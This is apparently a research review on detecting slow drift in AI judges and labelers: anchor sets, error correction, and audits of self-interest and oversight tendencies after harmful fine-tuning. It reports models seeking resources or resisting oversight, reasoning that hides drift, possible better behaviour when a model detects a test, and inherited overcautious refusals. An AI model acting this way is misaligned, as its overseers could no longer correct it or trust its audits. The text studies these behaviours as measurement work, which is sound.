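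The formula for the bets gives a rough estimate of the tradeoff between pooling the topics and betting on each one separately. HelpSteer2 has six topics, so separate anchor bets would mean 60 bets and a threshold of $600. If the judge changes on only one of six equally common topics, the pooled shift is a sixth as large. Pooled bets then need 36 times as many re-scorings as they would if all six topics shifted by the same amount, while separate bets need about eight times as many, because only one anchor in six comes from the affected topic and the threshold is higher. If all six topics do shift together, pooled bets are about eight times faster.

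Running both kinds of bet is a reasonable compromise. It takes 70 bets and a threshold of $700, so finding a general shift takes about 40 percent longer than with pooled bets alone. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) gives methods for running one detector per data stream.

Each stratum also needs to be weighted by its share of the real material. For example, a rare topic might make up 10 percent of all answers but half of the anchors. If the judge becomes 6 points stricter on that topic and 1 point more lenient on everything else, it will appear 2.5 points stricter on the unweighted anchor average, even though it has become 0.3 points more lenient on average across all answers.

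### Correcting the judge's mistakes

Researchers can also use human labels to correct the share of answers that a judge marks harmful. The correction uses two rates. *Sensitivity* is the share of human-labeled harmful answers that the judge also marks harmful, and *specificity* is the share of human-labeled harmless answers that it also marks harmless.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

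corrected share = (marked share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose 20 of 100 answers are harmful, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 70 percent. It correctly flags 18 of the 20 harmful answers and wrongly flags 24 of the 80 harmless ones, so it labels 42 percent of the answers harmful. The formula gives (0.42 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.12 / 0.60, or 20 percent, which is the true rate.

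Now the judge changes and its specificity falls to 65 percent. It wrongly flags 28 harmless answers instead of 24, although the answers are the same:

| | Original judge | Changed judge |
|---|---|---|
| Marked harmful | 42% | 46% |
| Corrected with the original judge's rates | 20% | 26.7% |
| Corrected with the judge's own rates | 20% | 20% |

The outdated correction makes the problem worse. The raw share rises by 4 points, but the corrected share rises by 6.7 because the formula divides the change by 0.60. Someone who trusted the corrected figure would conclude that harmful answers had increased by a third.

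Updating the correction for a new judge doesn't require new human labels. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, points out that the new judge can score the existing labeled items, which gives its sensitivity and specificity. An anchor set works well for this if it contains enough harmful and harmless items, but the developer has to know that the judge has changed.

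The corrected figure is also imprecise. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless anchors, the 95 percent confidence interval around the example's 20 percent runs from about 8 to 32 percent, even if the judge scores an unlimited number of other answers. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from estimating specificity on 100 items. Much of it cancels when comparing two sets of answers scored by the same unchanged judge, but not when each round has a new judge with its own estimated rates. The correction helps to estimate how much material is harmful, but it is poorly suited to detecting half-point drift.

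### New content that the anchors don't cover

Lee and colleagues' correction stays valid if harmful answers become more or less common, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Either rate can change without any change to the judge. For example, a judge may detect crude harmful answers but miss subtle ones, so its sensitivity depends on which kind the current assistant writes.

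*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Jiapeng Li, 2026) measured this effect with AI agents that fix software. Automated tests showed whether each fix worked, and three frozen judges rated the fixes without seeing the test results. Across 35 agents, the share of failed fixes that one judge, GPT-6 Sol, accepted as correct ranged from 2 to 69 percent. All three judges accepted more failed fixes from the stronger agents, even when comparing fixes for the same problems. In one upgrade, the tests showed a drop of 0.4 percentage points in the share of problems solved, which could be chance, while two of the judges' ratings showed gains of 8.0 and 9.6 points.

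A fixed anchor set can't reveal such errors, because neither the judge nor the anchors have changed. Jiapeng Li concludes that anchors can show that a judge is stable, but not that its verdicts on new answers are correct.

The same study tested reusing the error rates measured on the previous agent. Across 20 upgrades, correcting with these old rates increased the average error in the estimated difference between versions from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The judges' weak specificity explains much of this increase. GPT-5 mini, for example, typically accepted 66 percent of failed fixes and rejected 13 percent of working ones. The correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is only 0.21 for this judge, so any remaining error is multiplied almost fivefold.

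We don't know whether judges of harm behave the same way. It seems plausible that a more capable assistant would write harmful answers that look more acceptable, and that a labeler would miss more of them. Anchors from an early assistant wouldn't show this, because they contain only the kinds of harmful answers that assistant wrote.

One partial remedy is to estimate separate error rates for different kinds of answers, an extension that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes. This doesn't help with answers of a kind that humans haven't labeled yet, so developers also need to add current material to the anchor set.

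### Leaked anchors and ageing standards

Anchors can also end up in a later judge's training data. Suppose the original judge had an average signed gap of zero, and a new one has drifted by 3 points but learned the human labels for half the anchors. It matches those labels exactly, so the full anchor set shows a drift of only 1.5 points. If every anchor had leaked, the judge would seem to agree with people completely.

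A judge's answer to whether it has seen an item is unreliable. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Gemma 3 claimed 36 percent of the time to recognize a proposal that it couldn't identify. The paper counted a proposal as recognized only if the judge could identify its title. By that standard, the newer Qwen model recognized 29 percent of the proposals and the older one 12 percent. The two Qwen versions also differed more on recognized proposals, by an extra 0.155 standard deviations. Recognition may not be the cause, because those proposals were also older and had better reviews.

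A better safeguard is for the developer to keep part of the anchor set sealed and have the judge score it only occasionally, while using the open part in every round. If the open anchors show no drift but similar sealed ones show 3 points of drift, leakage is a likely explanation. Unlabeled items also help, because they have no human labels for a judge to learn.

Human standards also change, but this alone doesn't set off the alarm. The anchor labels are frozen, so an unchanged judge keeps the same gap from them even if people's views change. Updating the judge to follow newer views can set off the alarm. For example, raters in 2022 learned to prefer a frank answer to an equally harmless evasive one. A judge that adopted this rule would move away from older labels that had rewarded evasion. The alarm would correctly detect a changed judge, but developers shouldn't treat that change as an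 error.

Relabeling the same anchors separates the two movements. With new human labels,

change in gap = (change in judge's scores) − (change in human labels)

Suppose people used to mark 30 percent of the anchors harmful and now mark 26 percent, while the judge has gone from 33 to 31 percent. The gap between the judge and current opinion has grown from three points to five, because people moved by four points and the judge by only two. If the judge were compared only with the old labels, the gap would seem to have shrunk to one point. The old labels are still worth keeping, since they show how much of the change in the gap came from people.

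### Replacing anchors without losing the baseline

Sooner or later an anchor set needs new items. Yitao Li recommends refreshing it periodically but doesn't say how. If a team simply switches to a new set, the old and new readings aren't comparable. A judge might score 5 points above people on the old set and 2 points above them on the new one only because the new items are easier.

If a saved copy of the round-zero judge still runs, it can score the new anchors, so every later judge can still be compared with round zero. If the provider has retired that judge, the same later judge must score both sets before the team stops using the old set. Suppose the labels on the old set rose by 2.0 points between rounds zero and six. The round-six judge then scores the new set, and by round ten the labels on that set have risen by another 1.5 points. The total drift is 3.5 points, provided that both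 sets represent the same mix of material.

Scoring old and new material together also helps check the judge. When Jiapeng Li added eight new agents after the main study, the judges re-scored 100 of the original fixes alongside the new ones. Without that check, a change in the judges between the two batches could have looked like a difference between the agents.

Replacing the anchor set makes the estimate of total drift less certain. If every set has 1,000 items and 4 percent of labels flip while each set is in use, a single set can reliably detect a drift of 1.8 points. The minimum detectable drift rises to 2.5 points when the total is summed over two successive sets, and to 3.5 points over four. Frequent replacement therefore keeps the anchors current but makes slow drift across sets harder to detect. A team can limit this loss of sensitivity by keeping some of the original anchors in use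 throughout, as long as they haven't leaked.

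## Test questions with a measured smallest detectable drift

An audit of a model's own tendencies keeps the questions and the judge fixed while each new model writes fresh answers, whereas an anchor set keeps the answers fixed while the judge may change. In October 2026, Kaplan published a set of questions for this kind of audit, with measurements of the set's precision. The method comes from *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026), an earlier study of whether cheaper ways of running a model make its answers worse. The drift questions test what models say rather than how they label, but they are relevant to label drift because a model whose tendencies have shifted may become the next labeler.

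### Thirty questions asked six ways

The tests are built from *stems*, each a single question about one tendency, such as whether the model would let its operator stop or modify it. Kaplan wrote 30 stems on self-interest (whether the model declines resources or access that its task doesn't need) and 30 on accepting oversight. Another model rephrased each stem in six ways, which gives 180 prompts for each set. A third set has 35 clearly harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, without paraphrases.

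A judge, Llama 3.3 70B, sorted the replies into categories. On self-interest questions, a reply can seek the extra resource, decline it or hedge, and only declining counts as aligned. The score is the percentage of aligned replies, and drift is the difference in score between two versions of a model. Kaplan uses "drift" even for deliberate changes.

Answers to rewordings of the same question are correlated, so Kaplan calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole questions, each with all its rewordings. In some comparisons, this correlation tripled the variance.

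The tested models were Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason in writing before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which answers directly.

### Comparing a model with itself

For the null test, every model answered every prompt twice, so the true difference between the two sets of answers is zero. This holds even if the judge is poor, because a judge that wrongly rejects a third of good answers will do so about equally often in both sets.

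Across 40 model versions and settings, the two self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 points. Rises and falls largely canceled, so the average difference was 0.6 points, close to the 0.5 or so that chance alone would produce with 40 differences of this size. The 95 percent interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, which matches the expected 5 percent error rate. A 3-point change is therefore not unusual when the questions are run once before an update and once after it.

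A null test can also check the software. Kaplan's earlier study included a faster way of generating text that in theory leaves the model's output probabilities unchanged, so any difference in quality had to come from the implementation. The test exposed two programming errors during development.

For a labeling loop, the closest equivalent is to train twice on the same labels with different random seeds. Kaplan did this with the fully harmful training data described below. The two Qwen models drifted by 12.1 and 12.4 points, and the two Llama models by 30.6 and 25.3. The 5.3-point gap between the Llama runs is within the noise, but it is more than ten times the size of a half-point bias.

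### Known doses of harmful advice

A judge that called every reply aligned would pass the null test, so Kaplan also needed to show that the questions reveal real drift. Other researchers do this by simulation. Before measuring any model, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) simulated its main statistics once with no effect and once with a planted effect. Yes-or-no misalignment rates were fragile, so the study used average scores as its main measure.

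Kaplan planted the effect in the models by fine-tuning them on 6,000 answers to medical questions. A known share of the answers, the *dose*, was subtly harmful, and the rest were correct. The questions and the amount of training were the same at every dose.

The reference was a model trained only on the correct answers. Training on correct medical advice alone reduced refusals of harmful requests by 31 points in Qwen with its reasoning switched off and by 19 points in Llama, compared with the original models. Using the original models as the reference would have counted these drops as effects of the harmful answers.

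Each round of a labeling loop combines new labels with more training. To separate their effects, a developer could train two copies of a model on the same answers, one with the current labeler's verdicts and one with the round-zero labeler's. Any difference between the copies beyond the usual variation between training runs would come from the labels.

### How much of the noise comes from the judge

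Kaplan divided the variability of each self-interest comparison into three parts. The judge's inconsistency, measured by having it label the same replies twice, accounted for 2 to 16 percent. The models' randomness accounted for 73 to 96 percent. The remainder, up to 25 percent, arose because the difference between the two models varied from question to question.

A perfectly repeatable judge would therefore help very little. Where the judge's share was 16 percent, removing it would lower the minimum detectable drift from 3.2 points to about 2.9, as would asking a fifth more questions. But the 16 percent covers only random error, so it excludes any mistake the judge makes both times.

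This division would be different for a labeler that scores stored answers, because that test involves no newly written text, which is the largest source of noise here.

### The smallest drift the questions can find

The minimum detectable drift depends heavily on the model and the question set. Kaplan reports it in percentage points for comparisons in which little or nothing had changed:

| | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
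|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 2.5–3.2 | 5.2–5.7 | 11.1–14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 6.5–8.0 | 8.6–8.7 | 21.7–23.3 |
| Llama | 8.3–10.8 | 7.6–11.3 | 19.6–20.5 |

Qwen with reasoning gives the aligned self-interest answer about 95 percent of the time, so its answers vary little and a change is easier to detect. The variance of its answers is 0.05, compared with 0.23 for Llama, which gives the aligned answer 63 percent of the time. The harmful-request set is the least sensitive to drift because it has only 35 questions and no paraphrases. It could miss a 10-point fall in refusals more than half the time.

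Finding a half-point shift would take far more stems, even on the easiest model:

stems needed = 30 × (3.2 / 0.5)² ≈ 1,230

The most precise comparison, at 2.5 points, would reduce the number of stems needed to 750. For Qwen without reasoning, the number would be at least 5,000, and for Llama up to 14,000. With six phrasings and two samples of each, 1,230 stems require nearly 15,000 replies per model. Generating that many replies is manageable, but Kaplan also reviewed every stem by hand against four criteria, including that no reasonable reviewer would dispute the aligned answer.

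Asking the same 30 stems about 40 times as often should be nearly as precise as writing 1,200 new ones, and it may take less work. In the comparison behind the 3.2-point figure, almost all the noise came from the model's randomness and the judge rather than from differences between questions. But repetition would measure drift only on those 30 questions and could easily miss a small bias on others.

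A high starting score also makes these questions much better at detecting a model that gets worse than one that becomes more cautious, because a model that already gives the aligned answer 95 percent of the time can rise by only 5 points. In the harmful-request set, refusing always counts as aligned, and there are no harmless requests that an overcautious model might also refuse. A labeling loop that slowly made its models more cautious would therefore raise their scores.

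### How large a missed drift could be

A test may find no significant drift because it is too weak to detect it. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026), a guide to studying models' internal workings, warns that a null result is uninformative without a minimum detectable effect.

Kaplan gives an *equivalence bound* for each null result, which is the smallest range centered on zero that contains the whole 90 percent confidence interval. When Qwen's training data was 75 percent harmful and its reasoning was on, the measured change was −1.2 points, with an interval from −2.9 to +0.9. The bound is therefore ±2.9 points, and a drift of half a point per round would still be within it after five rounds.

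Training Llama on correct advice also produced no significant change in self-interest (−2.2 points), but the bound there is ±8.6. Reporting both results as "no drift detected" would hide that one is three times as informative as the other.

Showing that a drift is below half a point takes slightly more stems than detecting a half-point drift. Even if the true drift were zero, a test would need about 1,340 stems for an 80 percent chance that its interval falls entirely within ±0.5 points.

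Developers should choose the tolerance before they see the results, because afterward they can always pick one that the results meet. In the earlier study, Kaplan fixed it in advance at 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. The drift study set its bounds after the experiments, with ±5 points as a reference. A tolerance of ±5 points would be far too loose for a labeling loop, since labels could drift half a point per round for ten rounds without exceeding it.

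### Why more questions don't fix a server difference

The same model can get different scores on the same test when it runs on different machines. The unmodified Qwen's self-interest score varied by up to about 3 points between server instances. In one comparison, the score was 2.8 points lower on a later instance than on the first, with a 95 percent interval from 0.3 to 5.6. If round zero runs on one instance and round five on another, the measured drift includes this difference, and adding more stems to the test does not remove it.

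Kaplan does not establish the cause. The study switched to a different graphics processor (GPU) after its first experiment, and hardware can change what a model writes. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. Computers round numbers as they add them, and different set-ups add them in a different order. When two words are almost equally likely to come next, the rounding can decide which one the model writes, and the rest of the answer may then change too. One reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 points on a small mathematics competition and 1 point on a larger test. But rounding should help some answers and hurt others, so it doesn't obviously explain a shift in one direction.

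The prompt can also change. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that when a run crosses midnight, otherwise identical set-ups can receive different text, and the resulting difference looks like a hardware effect. This could happen whenever the software inserts the date into the prompt.

The best solution is to run the old and new models side by side on one server, which requires keeping the old model's weights. Kaplan did this for Llama and for Qwen without reasoning, but not for Qwen's main results with reasoning on. Someone who audits a closed model through a provider can't choose the server and would have to average over many sessions. If scores typically varied by 1.5 points from session to session, detecting a half-point drift would take about 140 sessions for each version, no matter how many questions each session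 included.

### The same model with and without reasoning

Kaplan tested the same fine-tuned Qwen models with written reasoning on and off. The table gives the change in the self-interest score, in points, relative to training on correct advice:

| Harmful share | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
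| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

At 75 percent harmful data, the model's score fell 1.2 points with reasoning on, a drop too small to distinguish from zero. But the same weights scored 30 points lower with reasoning off. On new medical questions, this model gave harmful advice 2 percent of the time with reasoning and 42 percent without it. Its measured internal activity had moved 71 percent of the way to that of the fully harmful version, so the training had clearly affected the model.

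Very little reasoning was enough to hide most of the drift. In a separate experiment at the 75 percent dose, the measured drift fell from 20.9 points with no reasoning to 4.7 points after 256 tokens of reasoning, which was often cut off before the model had finished. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless dots also seemed to hide some of the drift, although that result is less certain.

Misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer made up less than 2 percent of replies, so the model did not seem to be planning something harmful and then covering it up. Kaplan suggests that the training examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also restore the effect of its original safety training. Reasoning pushes every version toward the top of the scale, which explains part of the effect but can't explain a 30-point difference.

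The main experiments' handling of long replies probably hid some drift too. Kaplan discarded the attempt and asked again when the model ran out of tokens before answering. A later experiment instead cut the reasoning off after 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, and a drift of about 4 points was then detectable at the 75 percent dose.

### A labeler audited in one setting and used in another

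Reasoning takes time and money, so a developer might well audit a labeler with reasoning on, then turn it off to label hundreds of thousands of answers. If the labeler's verdicts followed the same pattern as Qwen's replies, it could pass every audit while its labels shifted, and the next model would learn from those labels.

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested verdicts, which Kaplan did not. Five models judged 100 moral scenarios with reasoning on and off, three times in each setting. The majority verdict changed between the two settings on 1 percent of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash and on 9 percent for Qwen3.5-397B. Some of this is noise, since up to 7 of the 100 verdicts varied between repeats within a single setting. These models had not gone through harmful training either, so the results provide little evidence about how much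 drift reasoning can hide in a labeler.

Reasoning can make models look more or less safe. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) found that all four Qwen3 models it tested were more misaligned with reasoning on. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the misalignment rate on one safety benchmark was 23 percent with reasoning and 8 percent without. In *SafeRBench* (2025), reasoning made mid-sized Qwen3 models safer but the smallest and largest ones riskier. Reasoning may also make models more consistent judges. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tested whether longer answers swayed a judge, and found that the judge's average consistency was 83 percent with reasoning and 74 percent without.

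A developer therefore can't pick one setting as the worst case and test only that. The audit should use the setting in which the labeler will work, and also testing the other may reveal changes that don't appear in the first. The setting must also stay the same from round to round. The unmodified Qwen scored 95.6 percent on self-interest with reasoning on and 82.8 percent with it off, so changing the setting between audits would produce a large apparent drift in a model that had not changed.

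### Do the judge's biases cancel?

Kaplan argues that a drift test doesn't need a judge more capable than the model, because the judge's biases cancel if they are the same before and after. This is largely right for a constant error, such as always scoring half a point too low. But when a judge sorts replies into two classes, its mistakes also shrink the change it measures, by the same factor that Rogan and Gladen's correction divides by:

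measured change = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true change

The judge used for Kaplan's medical results correctly labeled all the correct answers in a check, but only 77 percent of the harmful ones. With a perfect judge, the measured 40-point gap between Qwen's two reasoning settings at the 75 percent dose would therefore be about 52 points.

The formula assumes that the judge is equally accurate on both versions. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, gives an example where it isn't. The judge recognizes 90 percent of the old version's good answers and 95 percent of bad answers, and the new version's true share of good answers is 2.0 points higher. If the judge recognizes only 87 percent of the new version's good answers, perhaps because their style lowers its ratings, the measured share falls by 0.25 points.

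Much smaller differences would spoil a search for slow drift. If 95 percent of replies are good, a drift of half a percentage point would appear as a fall of about 0.43 points with this judge. The same fall would appear without any drift if the share of good replies the judge recognized were 0.45 points lower.

This happened with real data in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on biology questions, but two judges scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower. Both judges graded Qwen's answers much more accurately than Gemma's. Two rounds of one model should be more alike than two models from different companies, so the error should be smaller between rounds, but nobody has measured it for a labeling loop.

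Kaplan cites the null test as direct evidence that biases cancel. The test shows this only for two samples from the same model, which have the same style and make the same kinds of mistakes. The judge may treat a retrained model's writing differently.

The study has some evidence that biases don't always cancel. Some replies were based on a misreading of the question, for instance that it was about the user's situation, but the judge still had to put them in a category. Excluding these replies reduced the 2.8-point gap between servers to 0.3 points, and the 30.4-point drift without reasoning to 27.5. The large effects remain, but how the judge scores these replies can change a result by several times the half-point drift a labeling loop might produce.

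#### Keeping the judge the same

The argument also depends on the judge being the same both times, which using the same model name doesn't guarantee. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) sent a hosted model identical requests to rank ten candidates. Its rankings on consecutive days had an agreement score of 0.78, below the 0.99 the study required. Repeats on the same day agreed no better, so the cause was not a gradual change in the model. They also ran a model on their own server with software designed to avoid the problem, but this helped only when traffic was light, and heavy traffic raised disagreement 8.4-fold. Many candidates were almost tied, which makes this close to a worst case. Yes-or-no labels on clear material should be much steadier.

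Kaplan stored every reply, so one judge can later score old and new replies together. That judge must stay outside the training loop. If each round's labeler also scores the audit, its bias changes along with the models, and the audit can't separate changes in the labeler from changes in the models.

#### Changes the judge can't see

Kaplan acknowledges that a drift entirely within the judge's blind spots will go undetected. Related models are especially likely to share blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially related models, because a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have made the same mistake. In a labeling loop, a judge trained on an early labeler's verdicts might mark that labeler's excess caution as correct in every later round.

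Kaplan describes the judge, Llama 3.3, as coming from a different family than the tested models, but it is closely related to one of them, Llama 3.1. The same main shifts also appeared with a second judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the results for Llama do not depend on the first judge alone.

The questions can also miss drift. In a preliminary run on seven tendencies, the fully harmful training lowered the overall score by only 2.6 points, within the noise, while the self-interest score fell by about 18. Kaplan then wrote new questions on self-interest and oversight, the two areas where scores had changed most, but someone looking for an unknown bias wouldn't know which areas to choose.

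### Small models and obvious tests

The tested models have only 8 and 9 billion parameters, and most doses had a single training run. The drift was deliberate and mostly large. At doses of 1, 5 and 7.5 percent, Qwen showed no detectable change with reasoning on, and Kaplan didn't test those doses with reasoning off, where a change would be more likely to appear. At 25 percent without reasoning, the score fell by 4.7 points, which is not clearly different from zero. If smaller doses have proportionally smaller effects, a half-point drift would correspond to about 160 harmful answers among the 6,000. No test with a known dose has shown that these questions can detect a drift that small.

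The questions also look like tests. Two judges rated how likely each one was to come from a test rather than a real user, and the average rating was 6 out of 7. A model that behaves better when it detects a test could make the whole method fail. Kaplan found no sign of this. The self-interest questions that looked most like tests drifted no less than the others. But the comparison covers only 30 stems, all written for the study, with no questions from real users as a baseline.

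## Tracking expressed values through one training run

Kaplan's tests compare finished models, so they can't show when during training a tendency changed. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) saved copies of models, called *checkpoints*, throughout a single training run and asked each one the same questions.

The study covered the two usual stages that follow pretraining. In *supervised fine-tuning*, a model learns to imitate example answers. In *preference training*, it learns from pairs of answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. A labeler's verdicts usually enter training at this second stage, so a biased labeler can do more damage if that stage easily changes a model's values.

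### From 550 questions to a score

The questions come from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts that people in 75 countries wrote to start conversations about values. GPT-4o reworded the prompts as questions. The researchers grouped them by similarity and kept 11 topics on which people clearly disagree, including immigration, abortion and the death penalty. GPT-4o then filtered out questions that didn't involve a conflict of values, and the researchers drew 50 at random from each topic, for a total of 550. One of the questions is "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?"

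Each checkpoint answered every question five times. GPT-4o read each answer and estimated the probabilities that the answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. Answers that took no position counted as neutral. Averaging these probabilities over the answers and questions gives three shares for each topic, such as 0.40 support, 0.35 neutral and 0.25 oppose. Two of the researchers checked 100 classified answers and found 92 percent agreement with GPT-4o.

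### Drift magnitude and drift time

*Drift magnitude* is the change in one of these shares over a training stage:

drift magnitude = share at the end − share at the start

*Drift time* is the fraction of the stage that passes before the share comes within the 95 percent confidence interval of its highest or lowest point. In an invented run of 1,000 steps, the neutral share on immigration might change like this:

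| Training step | 0 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 700 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral share | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The drift magnitude is 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25. The peak is 0.62. If its confidence interval runs from 0.56 to 0.68, the share first enters that interval at step 200, so the drift time is 200 / 1,000 = 0.2.

Drift time is a poor measure of slow drift. If the neutral share rose steadily by half a point over the whole run, it would stay inside the interval from the first step, and the drift time would be zero. A low drift time can therefore mean that a value changed early or that the change was too small to measure.

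### Fine-tuning set most values early

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned each of four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, separately on two datasets. WildChat contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains instructions and answers written mostly by an older OpenAI model.

With WildChat, the smallest Llama model's neutral share on immigration rose by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. The run lasted about 6,000 steps and the researchers saved a checkpoint every 500, so a drift time of 0.09 corresponds roughly to the first checkpoint, and most of the change may have happened before then. With Alpaca, the same model's neutral share rose by only 0.01, while its support for immigration rose by 0.15.

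The models moved toward the stances in their training examples. Among the conversations and examples related to the 11 topics, 72 percent of those in WildChat were neutral, while 67 percent of those in Alpaca were supportive. Of 500 neutral WildChat conversations examined more closely, 62 percent were refusals and the rest were balanced answers. GPT-3.5's tendency to refuse thus passed to a later model through ordinary text. *Value Drifts* uses "drift" for any change, but this change was also unintended, since both collections are mainly meant to teach models to follow instructions.

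In 2026, Google DeepMind found a similar pattern in much stronger models. Its researchers fine-tuned the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash but skipped later stages such as reinforcement learning. The resulting models scored much like the released versions on tests of unsafe answers, unnecessary refusals and cheating on programming tasks. The researchers do not extend this finding to other model families, and say it may not hold for future Gemini versions.

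Fine-tuning data in a labeling loop therefore needs auditing as much as preference labels do. Constitutional AI also fine-tuned its assistant on answers that a model had rewritten, so that model's bias could enter before any labeler compared two answers.

### When a "minimal" shift is 27 points

After fine-tuning, the researchers trained the models on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, two widely used collections of preference pairs, and compared three training methods. PPO is a form of reinforcement learning that uses a separate preference model. DPO, which Roe and colleagues used, trains directly on the pairs. SimPO is a simpler variant of DPO that doesn't compare the model with its starting version.

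Bhatia and colleagues conclude that this stage causes "minimal to no value drift". Their results for UltraFeedback show these changes in the neutral share:

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate change | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

"Minimal" seems too weak a word for these shifts. The neutral share fell in all nine cases, by 0.13 on average. SimPO raised support for action on climate change by 0.27, more than the 0.15 that fine-tuning on Alpaca added to support for immigration. The shifts are smaller than the largest effects of fine-tuning but far larger than a half-point bias.

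Some of the smaller shifts could be noise, because each topic has only 50 questions. If the change in a share has a standard deviation of 0.3 across questions, the minimum detectable drift is 2.8 × 0.3 / √50, or about 12 points, for one topic and 3.6 points for all 550 questions together. Detecting a drift of half a point would take about 28,000 questions. The nine results are also not independent, because they share questions and training data.

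Since refusals count as neutral, the models may simply have refused less often. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used Dolci, an open collection of preference pairs, to train models from two families with DPO. The models then refused fewer harmful requests. Some of the chosen answers in Dolci complied with unsafe requests. A stance score can't distinguish fewer refusals from less balanced answers, so a test of harmlessness would need to count refusals separately.

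One round of preference training also doesn't show what ten would do, because the first round looks the same whether the shift later grows or levels off. In the UltraFeedback results, most changes came in the first half of training, but the pairs stayed the same throughout. Each round of a labeling loop brings new answers and new labels, so the shift might not level off in the same way.

### A deliberately widened value gap

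Bhatia and colleagues attribute the smaller changes in preference training to a low *value gap*, meaning that the chosen and rejected answers express nearly the same values. In UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, most pairs on the 11 topics differed much more in style, such as length or tone, than in stance.

A test of this explanation used two answers that Qwen2.5-72B wrote to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a value and one opposing it. The supporting answer was always preferred in one version of the experiment and always rejected in the other. On immigration, DPO raised support in the WildChat-trained Llama model by 0.53 when support was preferred, and raised opposition by 0.46 when opposition was preferred. The corresponding increases were 0.15 and 0.02 with SimPO, and 0.00 and 0.08 with PPO.

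The full results cover all 11 topics and also a Llama model fine-tuned on Alpaca. Averaging them gives the rise in the preferred stance, in percentage points:

| Fine-tuned on | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Support | 0 | 42 | 17 |
| WildChat | Opposition | 5 | 49 | 1 |
| Alpaca | Support | 5 | 11 | 2 |
| Alpaca | Opposition | 36 | 27 | 2 |

The experiment clearly shows that preference training can change values when the pairs differ enough. Its results for the three methods are less certain. The researchers conclude that PPO largely preserves the values from fine-tuning because it penalizes the model for moving away from its starting version. That holds for the WildChat model, but in the Alpaca model PPO raised opposition by 36 points on average, more than DPO did. The paper prints the same shifts for a Qwen model, presumably by mistake, so it's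 unclear which of the two models the figures belong to.

The researchers also argue that DPO strengthens a stance the model already leans toward but only partly reverses it. The averages for the WildChat model don't show this, since opposition rose at least as much as support. The researchers attribute SimPO's small changes to its design, because its training push weakens once the model prefers the chosen answer by a set margin. But DPO's learning rate was 20 times that of PPO and SimPO, which could account for much of the difference. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that PPO or SimPO will protect a model from a biased labeler.

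### Measuring the gap in AI-labeled pairs

Preference pairs exist before anyone trains on them, so a developer could measure their value gap first and get an early sign of per-round bias. *Value Drifts* measured the gap as a distance, which has no direction. For drift, the sign is essential:

signed value gap = average of (score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer)

Suppose a judge scores every answer for caution from 0 to 1. If the preferred answer scores 0.4 higher than the rejected one in half the pairs and 0.4 lower in the other half, the average distance between them is 0.4 but the average signed gap is zero. If the preferred answer scores 0.02 higher in every pair, the distance looks negligible, even though every label favors caution.

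To find out how much of the gap comes from a change in the labeler, the current labeler and a saved copy of the round-zero labeler can both label the new pairs. Only pairs on which they disagree affect the difference. Each of those pairs counts twice, because the chosen and rejected answers trade places:

change in gap = 2 × share of labels that flip × average extra caution of the newly chosen answer

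If 4 percent of labels flip and the newly chosen answers are more cautious by 0.10 on average, the gap in average caution between chosen and rejected answers grows by 0.008. That change is easy to detect. If the two answers in a flipped pair typically differ by 0.3 in caution, 10,000 independent pairs are enough to detect a change of about 0.003, and the 182,831 pairs in Constitutional AI would have been enough to detect one of 0.0008. A fixed judge from outside the training loop must score caution. As with an anchor set, human labels are needed only to find a bias that the round-zero labeler already had.

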